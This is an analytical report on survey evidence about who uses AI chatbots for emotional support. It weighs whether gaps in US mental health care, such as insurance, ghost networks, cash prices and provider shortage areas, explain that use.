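In the seven-country survey, better-off people were more likely to have used a chatbot for emotional support, although poorer people should use them more if cost keeps people from human care and pushes them towards chatbots. Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked respondents to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder, with the best-off people in society at the top. Of those on the bottom three rungs, 17 percent had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 26 percent on rungs four to seven and 45 percent on the top three.

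In the study, age separated users from non-users more sharply than socioeconomic status did. Among existing users, status was the strongest predictor of how favourably they regarded chatbots: how far they trusted them, what benefits they saw and how inclined they were to use them. That effect came mainly from people near the very top of the socioeconomic ladder.

There are other reasons to treat the result with caution. The respondents were members of an online panel, and the ladder measures how people see their own standing, not their income. *AI as a listening ear*, published by the researchers' university, Leiden, blurs this distinction by referring to "higher incomes". The study compared users with non-users on one trait at a time, so differences in age or education may explain some of the difference in status. People who tend to agree with survey statements might also place themselves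 high on the ladder and praise chatbots, a bias the researchers acknowledge in general terms.

The differences between countries look even less reliable. The share of users ranged from 20 percent in France to 59 percent in Britain. But each of the seven countries had between 184 and 200 users, while the number of non-users ranged from 128 to 750. This suggests that recruitment continued in each country until there were about 200 users. If so, the British figure may reflect how the panel company sent out its invitations as much as how Britons behave.

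The researchers had expected chatbots to make support more accessible to everyone. They suggest that better-off people began using them for support first because they adopt new technology earlier and are more comfortable with it. That seems plausible, so differences in use by social status may have nothing to do with access to care.

In the United States, adults without health insurance report more use of chatbots for mental health than adults with insurance. This sounds like a contradiction of the seven-country survey, since uninsured people are mostly not well off. Both can be true at once, because uninsured people are a small part of the lower-status population. Suppose that 1,000 Americans divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

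| Group | People | Use a chatbot for support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher status, insured | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Lower status, insured | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Lower status, uninsured | 100 | 35 | 35% |

Higher-status people are more likely to use chatbots than lower-status people (40 percent against 22 percent), and uninsured people are more likely to use them than insured people (35 percent against 27 percent). Here, familiarity with technology raises use among higher-status people, while lack of insurance raises it among some lower-status people.

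Age alone could explain the difference between insured and uninsured adults, even if the cost of care had no effect. Nearly all Americans over 65 have Medicare, so uninsured adults are mostly under 65, and younger adults use chatbots more for everything. A comparison by insurance status therefore has to account for age before it can show whether cost matters.

Among the American adults whom Ueda and colleagues surveyed, people in households earning under $40,000 a year had almost exactly the same odds of weekly use as people in households earning $125,000 or more. The odds ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.45, which doesn't support a strong effect of income in either direction. The sample excludes everyone aged 50 and over, so age is less likely to distort the comparison.

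Place of residence is another rough measure of access, since mental health providers cluster in and around cities. Hao Yu, one of the researchers behind the RAND surveys, told Powell that AI has advantages especially for people in rural and remote areas that are short of clinicians. The survey found no sign that young people outside metropolitan areas use chatbots for advice more than others do, but it included too few of them to settle the question. Only 132 respondents in the analysis lived outside metropolitan areas, and 22 of them had used a chatbot for advice. Metropolitan youth had slightly higher odds of use, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.09, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 2.08, so rural youth could have nearly double the odds of urban youth or about half.

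### Race and ethnicity

Use is higher in several minority groups. In the adult survey, the odds of weekly use were 2.09 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents, and 1.40 times as high for Hispanic respondents. In the study of 675 students, Asian students had about twice the odds of their peers, and in Ontario, racialised pupils used AI for emotional support more than white pupils did. In the second RAND survey, the odds ratio was 2.50 for young people who were not white, Black or Hispanic, but Black youth were no more likely than white youth to have tried it (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.40 to 1.55).

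Minority status fits the claim about a gap in care better than any other personal trait. Ueda and colleagues point to stigma, limited access and cultural mistrust as barriers that keep minority groups from ordinary care, and the differences between groups remained after they adjusted for income, education and symptoms. But only limited access is a gap in care in the sense used here, and these explanations are guesses because neither survey asked respondents for their reasons.

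### Who uses chatbots often

Far more people use chatbots for support occasionally than frequently, so a trait that predicts any use mostly describes occasional users. To study reliance, researchers have to compare frequent users with everyone else, and very few have. The table gives adjusted odds ratios, with 95 percent intervals in brackets, from the two American surveys that examined both any use and frequent use.

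| Trait | Any use, ages 12–21 (McBain and colleagues) | Monthly use among users, ages 12–21 (McBain and colleagues) | Weekly use, ages 18–49 (Ueda and colleagues) | Heavy use, ages 18–49 (Ueda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, compared with male | 2.10 (1.36–3.23) | 1.16 (0.53–2.58) | 1.02 (0.83–1.26) | 1.00 (0.65–1.52) |
| Black, compared with white | 0.79 (0.40–1.55) | 5.45 (1.44–20.66) | 2.09 (1.55–2.82) | 2.77 (1.62–4.74) |
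| Recent or current contact with care | 1.89 (1.18–3.03) | 0.71 (0.29–1.72) | 2.14 (1.59–2.89) | 1.85 (0.95–3.61) |
| Depressive or anxiety symptoms | Not measured | Not measured | 1.71 (1.36–2.15) | 1.58 (0.99–2.52) |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | Not measured | Not measured | 1.03 (0.78–1.36) | 2.42 (1.49–3.95) |
| No close friend to confide in | Not measured | Not measured | 0.80 (0.59–1.07) | 1.12 (0.64–1.97) |
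| Lowest income group, compared with highest | Not measured | Not measured | 1.01 (0.70–1.45) | 0.73 (0.34–1.55) |

The clearest contrast between use and heavy use concerns suicidal thoughts. People who had thought about killing themselves in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health in a typical week, once the researchers had accounted for symptoms of depression and anxiety. But they had more than twice the odds of being heavy users, and the result held when Ueda and colleagues defined heavy use in other ways. This is worrying because the people who spend the most time on this include a disproportionate number of those at greatest risk. The finding doesn't show which came first. Suicidal people may write to chatbots for longer because they are in more pain or can't tell anyone else, or long conversations with a chatbot may make some people worse.

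Adults who were seeing a professional had about twice the odds of both weekly and heavy use. The heavy-use figure compares heavy users with everyone else in the sample, including non-users, so it may only reflect that people in care are more likely to use AI for support at all. There is no sign that users in care use it more intensively than other users. In the RAND survey, which compared monthly users only with other users, the ratio for those who had spoken to a physician was below 1, but the interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

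Most heavy users had seen a mental health professional at some point. In the adult survey, 83 of the 99 heavy users (84 percent) had done so, compared with 70 percent of the whole sample. Even 70 percent is high, but these were paid volunteers who had agreed to a survey about seeking help. People whose treatment was entirely in the past had 1.98 times the odds of heavy use compared with people who had never had any. The survey had no question about why they had stopped. Some may have lost a therapist they could no longer pay for, which would be a clear gap in care, while others may have got better or disliked therapy.

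It also found no link between heavy use and having nobody to confide in, but the interval is wide enough to include nearly double the odds.

Among young people who had used a chatbot for advice, Black users had 5.45 times the odds of white users of doing so at least monthly, a difference large enough to attract attention. The estimate is based on 16 Black users, and its interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66, so the difference could be modest or very large. McBain and colleagues say that the sample was small and the question needs more work. Results for such small groups can also vary widely between the two surveys. In the first, Black users had much lower odds than white users of finding the advice helpful (odds ratio 0.15). In the second, all 16 Black users gave the same answer, almost certainly that it was helpful.

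Black Americans probably do use chatbots for support more often than white Americans, but the figure of five times is not a reliable measurement of the difference. In another survey, Surgo Health, a US company that studies health behaviour, found that 18 percent of Black youth and 6 percent of white youth used AI daily or weekly for emotional support, according to an article reproduced in YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Black adults were also more likely to be heavy users in Ueda and colleagues' survey.

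### How thin the evidence on reliance is

Almost everything known about frequent users in these surveys comes from 99 heavy users in one sample of paid volunteers and about 80 young people who sought advice monthly. Groups this small can reveal very large differences but will usually miss moderate ones. For example, the RAND researchers found no significant effect of age on monthly use, but the ratio for those aged 15 to 17 was 2.45, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.27. Age could therefore have a large effect that this survey did not detect.

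The definitions are loose as well. Using a chatbot once a month is not reliance by most people's standards. Ueda and colleagues classed people as heavy users if they used AI for mental health every day for any length of time, five or six days a week for at least 30 minutes, or three or four days a week for at least an hour. They describe these people as regularly spending hours on it, but 53 of the 99 could qualify through daily use alone, even if they spent only five minutes at a time. A widow who writes to ChatGPT for an hour every Sunday and talks to nobody else would not count as a heavy user, although her kind of reliance matters most for the claim about a gap in care.

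Many people who write to a chatbot every week about their mental health evidently don't think of it as one of their main supports. Ueda and colleagues asked respondents to name up to three sources they usually turn to with mental health concerns. Only 343 named generative AI tools, although 638 had said they used AI for this purpose every week. Well over half of the sample named family, and well over half named friends.

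Studies that recruit only frequent users cannot fill this gap. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, surveyed 270 people in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support. This sample is useful for learning what regular users get from ChatGPT, but it can't show how they differ from occasional users and non-users, because it includes neither. All of these surveys also depend on what people remember about their own habits. A study linking real ChatGPT histories to depression scores avoids this weakness.

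The most direct way to find out who relies on chatbots would be to ask people what place the chatbot has in their lives. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, a British survey, included such a question for people who used general-purpose chatbots for support, with answers from "main source of support" to "occasional curiosity". But it was about where people turned after a therapy app left the country, and people who had already chosen an AI for their emotional problems are a poor guide to everyone else. A national survey would need to ask a random sample large enough to include several hundred people who answer "main source of support", and ask the same people what care they had tried to get.

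## Cost and insurance: why having cover is not the same as getting care

Few surveys of chatbot users ask what care people have tried to get, but some ask whether they have health insurance. An insured patient still needs a provider who accepts her plan and an affordable appointment soon enough to help. A survey that asks only about insurance will record her as having access to care even if she has phoned every therapist in her plan's directory and none would see her.

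Denise, a hypothetical 31-year-old, stocks shelves 25 hours a week, earns $1,500 a month and has Medicaid in a state that expanded it. She has had panic attacks since the spring and wants to see a therapist every week. Like most states, hers pays private insurers to run much of its Medicaid programme, so she belongs to a plan with its own network of providers. She pays little or nothing for a visit, so she can afford weekly therapy if she can find a therapist in the network.

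### Who accepts which insurance

About a third of American therapists in private practice take no insurance. *Insurance acceptance and cash pay rates for psychotherapy in the US* (Zhu, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) covers the listings of 175,083 therapists in the *Psychology Today* directory, where therapists pay a monthly fee to advertise. In these listings, 64.9 percent of therapists said they accepted some form of insurance. The share averaged 90.5 percent across North Dakota counties and 51.5 percent across Tennessee counties. Therapists too busy to need advertising are missing from the directory, and they may be even less willing to accept insurance.

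The listings also don't show which insurance a therapist accepts. Axios' *A third of psychologists won't take insurance* (2024) reports an American Psychological Association survey of 853 psychologists. Fierce Healthcare's *Most mental health practitioners satisfied with work, financially stable, SimplePractice finds* covers a survey by a company that sells software to therapists. *Trends in Psychiatrist-Led Care for Medicare Part B Enrollees* (Havlik, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) uses billing records to count the psychiatrists who treat patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs. More than half of Medicare members instead have Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. *Impact of insurance type on outpatient mental health treatment of US adults* (Chwastiak, Graupensperger and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that one-third of psychiatrists do not accept new patients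 with private insurance.

| Provider | Medicaid | Medicare | Private plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 35% (2015) | 33% (traditional, 2022) | About two-thirds |
| Psychologists | No figure | 36% (traditional), 26% (Medicare Advantage), both 2024 | 58% (2024) |
| Therapists in the software company's survey | About 25% | About 20% | No figure |

The Medicaid figure for psychiatrists is more than ten years old, and it had fallen from 48 percent in 2011. A study published in *Health Affairs* in February 2026 linked lists of doctors enrolled in Medicaid to records of the patients they treated. Enrolled doctors can treat Medicaid patients but don't have to, and in 2021 almost 28 percent of them treated none, according to Healthcare Dive. Among psychiatrists the share was more than 40 percent, the highest of the specialties compared (Patient Care Online, 2026).

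The number of psychiatrists billing traditional Medicare also fell, by 16.8 percent between 2014 and 2022, while the number of active psychiatrists rose by 12.1 percent. Because many patients left traditional Medicare for Medicare Advantage over the same years, the number of psychiatrists per 100,000 remaining members fell less sharply, from 67.8 to 63.1. Training more psychiatrists evidently doesn't guarantee that more will see patients with public insurance.

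### Fees and paperwork

Among the psychologists outside all insurance networks, 82 percent cited insufficient payment as a reason for staying out, 62 percent cited paperwork such as getting an insurer's approval before treatment, and 52 percent worried that insurers would not pay reliably. Nearly half had accepted insurance in the past and stopped.

In *Using Demand Analysis to Examine Private Practice Mental Health Providers’ Decision*, Lehrbach, Last and colleagues (2026) asked 326 private-practice therapists to rank their reasons for not taking insurance, and found the same order. Low fees came first and the work of submitting claims second, whether the insurer was Medicaid, Medicare or a private company. All of these therapists took no insurance for at least half of their clients, so the survey can show why providers don't take insurance but not how many don't.

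Their complaint about fees has some basis. Medicare paid $100.62 for a 45-minute therapy session in 2001 and $103.20 in 2024, but overall prices rose by 75 percent, so the 2024 fee is worth about $59 in 2001 money. Medicaid usually pays even less. Zhu and colleagues put its average fee at $82.77 a session, compared with the $143.26 that therapists charge patients who pay for themselves. In Pennsylvania, the Medicaid fee was $39.

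Nebraska is the exception. Its Medicaid programme paid $187.96, more than the average cash price there, and 87.1 percent of therapists in the average Nebraska county accepted insurance, one of the highest shares in the country. This is consistent with fees mattering, but it is only one state, and the 87.1 percent counts therapists who accept any insurance, not Medicaid in particular. Lehrbach and colleagues acknowledge that before their survey there was no systematic evidence that higher fees or less paperwork would bring more therapists into insurance networks. Therapists also have an interest in saying that insurers should pay them more.

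### Ghost networks

Denise starts with her plan's directory. Some of the providers listed may have retired, moved away or never agreed to treat the plan's members. A directory with many such entries is called a ghost network, and it can make a plan appear to meet official standards when the plan has too few real providers.

The most detailed recent audit is *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The auditors chose five urban and five rural counties in five states, then picked four Medicare Advantage plans and two Medicaid plans in each county, for a total of 60 plans. They obtained each plan's directory in late 2023 and compared it with state licensing lists to see what share of local psychiatrists, psychologists and clinical social workers the plan included. They then checked the records of care for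 2023 to see which of the listed providers had treated anyone in the plan.

The networks were narrow. The average Medicaid plan listed 31 percent of the county's providers, and the average Medicare Advantage plan listed 16 percent. In the average Medicaid plan, 28 percent of listed providers were inactive, meaning they had provided no services to the plan's members that year. In the average Medicare Advantage plan, 55 percent were inactive. One Medicare Advantage plan listed 356 providers, of whom three had treated a member. At the other extreme, one plan had 24 inactive providers out of 272.

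A therapist with free slots could be inactive, and not a ghost, if no member of the plan asked for an appointment. The auditors therefore contacted a random sample of 331 inactive providers and got answers about 247 of them. They estimate that 72 percent of inactive providers should not have been in the directory. Forty-six percent no longer worked at any address listed, 21 percent did not accept the plan's patients, and 5 percent had administrative jobs and treated nobody. About two-thirds of the inactive providers came from Medicare Advantage plans, so the 72 percent estimate fits those plans better than Denise's.

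Two findings from an earlier report by the same office make it possible to follow her search further. About 45 percent of the providers who were actively treating Medicare or Medicaid patients were not taking new ones. Among those who were, about 24 percent had a wait of more than 30 days. Starting with 100 providers in Denise's county, the averages give roughly this:

| Stage of the search | Providers left |
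|---|---|
| Working in the county | 100 |
| Listed by her Medicaid plan | 31 |
| Treated at least one member of the plan in the past year | 22 |
| Taking new patients | 12 |
| Able to see her within 30 days | 9 |

This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages from two studies and the last two steps mix Medicare with Medicaid. It leaves out counsellors and marriage and family therapists, some of whom her plan may cover. It also ignores the wrong phone numbers the auditors found and the providers who treat only children or nursing home residents.

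Nine of the 31 listed providers could see her within a month, so a call to a random name in the directory has about a 30 percent chance of success. Five calls would all fail about one time in six. For someone in an average plan, the search is tedious but usually not hopeless. But plans vary widely, and one of the 20 Medicaid plans had no providers in its county. The shortage of providers in some places is a separate problem, and it is worst in rural areas.

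In Oregon, researchers compared the directories of the state's 15 Medicaid plans with claims from 2018 and found that 58.2 percent of listings were for providers who saw no Medicaid patients, according to The Lund Report. The figure was 67.4 percent for psychiatrists and others who prescribe mental health drugs. The Lown Institute's *“Ghost networks” abound in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid* describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of a plan run by the insurer Centene, which listed 28 child psychiatrists within 50 miles of a St. Louis suburb. Eleven of them saw no Medicaid patients that year, nine saw ten or fewer, and the other eight saw more than ten.

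All of these studies relied on records of care. In a secret-shopper survey, callers instead pose as patients and try to book an appointment, which can reveal disconnected numbers and full waiting lists that billing records don't show. A federal rule will require states to run these surveys of their Medicaid plans, but not until mid-2028 at the earliest. The HHS inspector general also recommended that the federal agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid use records of care to find inactive providers, and still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

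### The price of a session in cash

If Denise gives up on the directory, she can pay for therapy herself. At the average price of $143, four sessions a month would cost her $572, or 38 percent of her income. The true average is probably higher, because more than a third of the therapists in the directory did not publish a price, and those who charge more may be less willing to publish one. In the survey by Lehrbach and colleagues, where almost two-thirds of the therapists had doctorates, the median price was $200.

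Sixty-five percent of therapists in the same survey had a sliding scale that charged poorer clients less, with an average lowest fee of about $88. Four sessions a month at that price would still take 23 percent of Denise's income.

Cash prices also matter to people with private insurance if their therapist is outside the network or they haven't yet met their deductible. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that privately insured adults who had in-network therapy in 2017 averaged 9.4 visits that year. At $143 each, that many visits would cost about $1,350. Many households could find that much for something urgent but would hesitate to spend it on help with feeling anxious.

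### Insurance still makes a large difference

The study by Chwastiak and colleagues suggests that Medicaid is worth having for someone with depression, despite these obstacles. Trained clinicians interviewed a national sample between October 2020 and September 2022, and 1,833 adults aged 18 to 64 met the criteria for at least one of six mental disorders. Among them, 56.8 percent of those with Medicaid had received outpatient treatment in the past year, compared with 31.3 percent of the uninsured.

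After the researchers adjusted for income, education, severity and other traits, uninsured people had 0.37 times the odds of treatment of people with private insurance (interval 0.16 to 0.89). The ratio for people with Medicaid was 0.97, so there was no sign that they were less likely to get treatment than similar people with private plans, although the interval was wide (0.52 to 1.78).

This is consistent with the audits. A single visit counted as treatment, and so did an antidepressant prescription from a family doctor. Many Medicaid members also go to community mental health centres, whose salaried therapists are missing from the *Psychology Today* listings. Denise might get a prescription within a week or two and still be looking for a therapist at Christmas. The overall response rate was 3.7 percent, which is a weakness of the sample.

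Even so, 43 percent of the Medicaid members with a disorder received no treatment, so the claim about a gap in care applies to them as well as to the uninsured.

### What is happening to coverage

The number of Americans without insurance is rising, for reasons that have little to do with mental health. The largest change to take effect by December 2026 was the expiry of the extra marketplace subsidies at the end of 2025. Marketplace enrolment fell from a peak of 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million by February 2026, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). The Trump administration attributes the drop to its anti-fraud efforts, while KFF points out that it coincided with steep rises in what people had to pay. Enrolment kept falling. KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026) counts everyone who buys their own insurance,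 on or off the marketplaces, and finds a fall from 25.2 million in June 2025 to 20.5 million a year later.

People who stayed in the marketplace often got a worse plan. KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) shows that the average deductible rose by about $1,000 per person in 2026, which is the cash price of seven therapy sessions.

Some of those who dropped their plans probably found other insurance, but many did not. In the Commonwealth Fund survey that Steinzor describes, the uninsured share of adults aged 19 to 64 rose from 8.9 percent in 2024 to 11.2 percent in mid-2026. Another 12 percent had insurance when surveyed but had gone without it at some point in the year, and 23 percent were underinsured. Altogether, 46 percent of working-age adults lacked adequate insurance, and half had gone without some needed care because of cost.

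Most of the Medicaid losses from the 2025 federal budget law are still to come. In states that expanded Medicaid, the law requires many of the adults who gained coverage to work or volunteer 80 hours a month, or attend school at least half-time, as PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026) explains. The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

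Major changes to Medicaid under the law begin in 2027, but in late November 2026 the administration offered states six extra months before they have to remove anyone for not working (Associated Press, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026). Nebraska was the first state to apply the work rules, and its Medicaid director expected about 200 people to lose coverage on 1 August (Wernau, Levi and Gorenstein, *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules*, 2026). That number is small, but early data from the state support the fear that many people will lose coverage because of paperwork (Galewitz, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, 2026). Denise works about 108 hours a month, well over the required minimum, but she could still lose her Medicaid if her state can't confirm her hours and she misses a letter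 asking for proof.

### The KFF poll

The best evidence on whether insurance affects chatbot use comes from KFF (2026), which polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Most came from a randomly recruited panel and the rest from randomly dialled mobile phones. The margin of error for the full sample is 3 percentage points. Sixteen percent of respondents had used AI tools or chatbots in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional well-being.

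| Group | Used AI for mental health in the past year |
|---|---|
| All adults | 16% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 28% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 18% |
| Aged 50 and over | 8% |
| Black | 21% |
| Hispanic | 19% |
| White | 12% |
| Uninsured | 30% |
| Insured | 14% |

Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health. There was no such difference for physical health, which is a bit odd if cost drives people to chatbots, since an uninsured person with a bad knee also has to pay for care. One possible reason is that therapy involves repeated payments, while a knee may need only one visit. Another is age, which makes more difference to the use of AI for mental health than for physical health.

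This use included more than emotional support. Nine percent of all adults, a little over half of the 16 percent, had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they might with a companion. Eleven percent had looked up symptoms or conditions, 11 percent had asked for advice or coping skills, 10 percent had compared treatments, and 7 percent had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional care. People could give more than one answer.

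KFF also asked why people turned to AI for health, and most users wanted speed.

| Major reason for using AI for health | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Wanted quick or immediate information or support | 65% |
| Wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% |
| Felt more comfortable looking it up privately | 36% |
| Got test results before they could discuss them with a provider | 28% |
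| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% |
| Thought the information was as reliable as a provider's | 18% |

These reasons may not explain emotional use, because they come from everyone who had used AI for any kind of health question. Of the 458 people in that group, 407 (nearly nine in ten) had asked about physical health and 234 about mental health, so 183 must have asked about both and only 51 about mental health alone. Many of them may have been thinking of a rash or a blood test when they gave their reasons.

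Cost and the lack of a provider or appointment are the two reasons that clearly describe a gap in care. Their percentages also can't be added together, because one person could choose both. The share who gave at least one must lie between 19 and 37 percent. Among users under 30, 38 percent cited the lack of a provider or appointment and 29 percent cost, compared with 6 and 12 percent of users aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32 percent cited cost. Access therefore matters a good deal to young and poor users, although most users overall did not call it a major reason.

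### Who the 42 percent are

Of the 234 people who had used AI for their mental health, 42 percent (with a margin of error of 8 points) said they later followed up with a mental health professional. That is roughly 7 percent of all adults.

The poll's follow-up figures for physical and mental health are easy to confuse. For physical health, 58 percent followed up with a provider, compared with 42 percent for mental health. KFF's news release, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), gives the shares who did *not* follow up, so it lists 58 percent for mental health and 42 percent for physical health.

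KFF reports that 16 percent of all adults under 30 had used AI for mental health and not followed up, more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over. The share was higher among young adults because more of them had used AI this way. Of the 28 percent who had, 12 in every 28, or about 43 percent, did follow up, nearly the same as for users of all ages.

*AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, from the Texas policy organisation Texas 2036, suggests that AI may be replacing professional care for people who find care expensive or hard to get. The follow-up figures can't establish that, because the poll did not ask why people didn't follow up. Some of the 58 percent who did not see a professional had presumably asked about something minor, such as nerves before a job interview, while others may have wanted a therapist and failed to find one. Some of those who did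 see a professional may have been seeing a therapist already.

### Most users have insurance

Since uninsured adults were twice as likely to use AI for mental health, it is tempting to conclude that users are mostly uninsured. They are not, because uninsured people are a small part of the population. Suppose that one adult in ten is uninsured, which is close to the true figure, and apply KFF's percentages to 1,000 adults:

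| | Adults | Share who used AI for mental health | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Insured | 900 | 14% | 126 |
| All | 1,000 | 15.6% | 156 |

The total matches the 16 percent in the poll. Of the 156 users, 126, or 81 percent, have insurance.

Even if being uninsured caused the whole difference between 30 and 14 percent, giving everyone insurance like that of other Americans would have prevented only about a tenth of this use. By the same table's figures, if the uninsured had used AI at the same rate as everyone else, 14 of them would have been users instead of 30. That is 16 fewer people, or about a tenth of all users.

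This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The uninsured group in the poll was probably small, so the 30 percent could be several points off. Even if the true figure were 40 percent, three-quarters of users would have insurance. If instead 12 percent of adults were uninsured, 77 percent of users would have insurance.

Age probably also explains some of the difference, since uninsured adults tend to be younger and KFF did not adjust for this. Suppose 30 percent of uninsured adults are under 30, 45 percent are aged 30 to 49 and the rest are 50 to 64. Based on each age group's rate of use, about 18 or 19 percent of them would use AI for mental health even if insurance made no difference. Age would then explain more than a quarter of the 16-point difference, but less than half.

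More uninsured people should not change the national figure much either. The 5.3 million people the Congressional Budget Office expects to lose insurance are about 2 percent of American adults. If their use rose from 14 to 30 percent, the national figure would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, far less than it has risen from chatbots becoming more popular.

None of this shows that four in five users can get care. The 126 insured users would include Denise with her directory, and people who can't afford therapy because of their deductible. If nearly half of working-age adults have inadequate insurance, a gap in care could affect many more users than the uninsured alone. Answers to KFF's question about reasons suggest that it affects a minority, between 19 and 37 percent, though most of those answers came from people who had asked about their physical health.

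### Medicaid members are missing from the surveys

None of the major American surveys of chatbot use seems to report Medicaid members separately. KFF published figures only for the insured and the uninsured, so it puts Denise in the same category as a lawyer with a generous employer plan.

The insured average of 14 percent could hide a large difference between Medicaid members and people with other insurance. Suppose that 15 percent of adults have Medicaid and 75 percent have other insurance. The average would be 14 percent if 14 percent of each group used chatbots for mental health, but also if 25 percent of Medicaid members and only about 12 percent of people with other insurance did. The second case would be much better evidence for a gap in care, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two.

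Income is the nearest available substitute, and the income data give little support to the second possibility. KFF's later poll of 2,480 adults, in May 2026, found that about three in ten used AI for health information at least monthly, with little variation between income groups (KFF, 2026). The survey of adults under 50 by Ueda and colleagues also found no income difference in weekly use for mental health. But low-income adults include people with Medicaid, people with no insurance and people with a plan they can't afford to use, and KFF's later poll asked about health in general. A poll the size of KFF's would include perhaps 150 to 200 adults with Medicaid, enough to show whether their use is closer to 14 percent or 30 percent.

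## Too few providers: rural areas and waiting lists

Denise began her search with 100 providers in her county. Some rural counties have none at all, so a resident with excellent insurance can be worse off than she is. If a lack of providers leads people to use chatbots for support, rural people should do so more than city people, after allowing for differences such as age.

### How a place becomes a shortage area

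The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, keeps the official list of places with too few mental health providers. State offices apply to it for designations, which can cover a geographic area, a group of people within an area (often those with low incomes) or a single facility, such as a prison or a clinic.

An area qualifies as a shortage area mainly by its number of people per provider. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for Designation of Areas Having Shortages of Mental Health Professionals*, it can qualify with at least 9,000 people per "core" provider, at least 30,000 per psychiatrist, or both at least 6,000 per core provider and at least 20,000 per psychiatrist. Core providers are psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, clinical social workers, psychiatric nurse specialists, and marriage and family therapists.

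These thresholds drop by a quarter to a third in areas with "unusually high needs", where 20,000 people per psychiatrist is enough to count as a shortage. An area can have high needs because of poverty, addiction or many children, or because its ratio of people aged 65 or over to people aged 18 to 64 is above 0.25. The ratio for the United States is now about 0.3, so an area with an ordinary mix of ages can qualify as having unusually high needs.

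HRSA then gives each designation a score from 0 to 25, which helps decide where federal programmes send clinicians first. HRSA's *Finding HPSA, MCTA, or MUA/P scores* lists the seven parts of the score. (HPSA stands for health professional shortage area.) The detailed points are in HRSA's *Shortage Designation Management System (SDMS)* (2025), a manual for the state offices. Here is how they would apply to an invented county of 60,000 people with one psychiatrist and 15 other core providers:

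| Part of the score | Maximum | Invented county | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per provider | 7 | 60,000 per psychiatrist | 7 |
| People below the poverty line | 5 | 18% | 1 |
| People 65 and over, relative to those aged 18 to 64 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| People under 18, relative to those aged 18 to 64 | 3 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Alcohol misuse | 1 | Not in the worst quarter | 0 |
| Drug misuse | 1 | Not in the worst quarter | 0 |
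| Travel time to the nearest available provider outside the area | 5 | 45 minutes | 3 |
| Total | 25 | | 15 |

### What "percent of need met" means

HRSA calculates the "percent of need met" by dividing the number of providers an area has by the number needed to end its shortage. The invented county has high needs because of its age mix, so it would need three psychiatrists, one for every 20,000 people. It has one, so 33 percent of its need is met. The 15 psychologists, social workers and other therapists don't change this figure, because the county qualified as a shortage area on psychiatrists alone.

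With two more psychiatrists, the county would meet 100 percent of its need and have 5 psychiatrists per 100,000 people. The national average is 17.7, according to *Texas Rural Behavioral Health Workforce* (2026), from the University of Washington's WWAMI Rural Health Research Center. HRSA counts need as met when a county reaches a rather low minimum, and does not measure how many residents want care or get it.

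The figure covers only designated shortage areas, but people often read it as covering a whole state or the whole country. Becker's Behavioral Health, a trade publication, describes the national figure of 27.3 percent as the share of Americans' mental health needs that are met. *The Workforce Report*, from the advocacy group Inseparable, says that Rhode Island meets just over 58 percent of its need for mental health services. HRSA published that figure in 2024 for only the designated parts of Rhode Island, where about 394,000 of the state's 1.1 million people lived.

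The measure can also overstate supply. For geographic areas, HRSA assumes that each provider works 40 hours a week unless a state survey shows otherwise, and it doesn't ask whether they take insurance. Its designations for low-income groups are stricter. HRSA can count 4,000 Medicaid claims as one full-time provider and add the time providers spend with patients on a sliding scale. In March 2024, these and other population groups had 18 percent of their need met, compared with 32 percent for geographic areas, according to HRSA's *Designated HPSA Quarterly Summary* (2024). Denise's difficulty in finding a therapist who takes Medicaid would show up in the population-group figure but hardly at all in the geographic one.

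Other omissions make supply look smaller than it is. HRSA doesn't count federal clinicians, and the list of core providers leaves out ordinary mental health counsellors, of whom there were about 154,000 in 2023. The list also leaves out family doctors. Primary care providers, including family doctors, handled 32 percent of mental health office visits between 2012 and 2014, according to HRSA's *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025).

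### The latest counts

At the end of 2025, 6,807 mental health shortage designations covered 137.1 million people, about 40 percent of the US population. Removing them all would take 6,800 more practitioners, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. That number is small for 137 million people because the staffing thresholds for removing a designation are so low. HRSA's separate supply and demand model projects that by 2038 the country will be short of almost 100,000 psychologists and almost 100,000 mental health counsellors.

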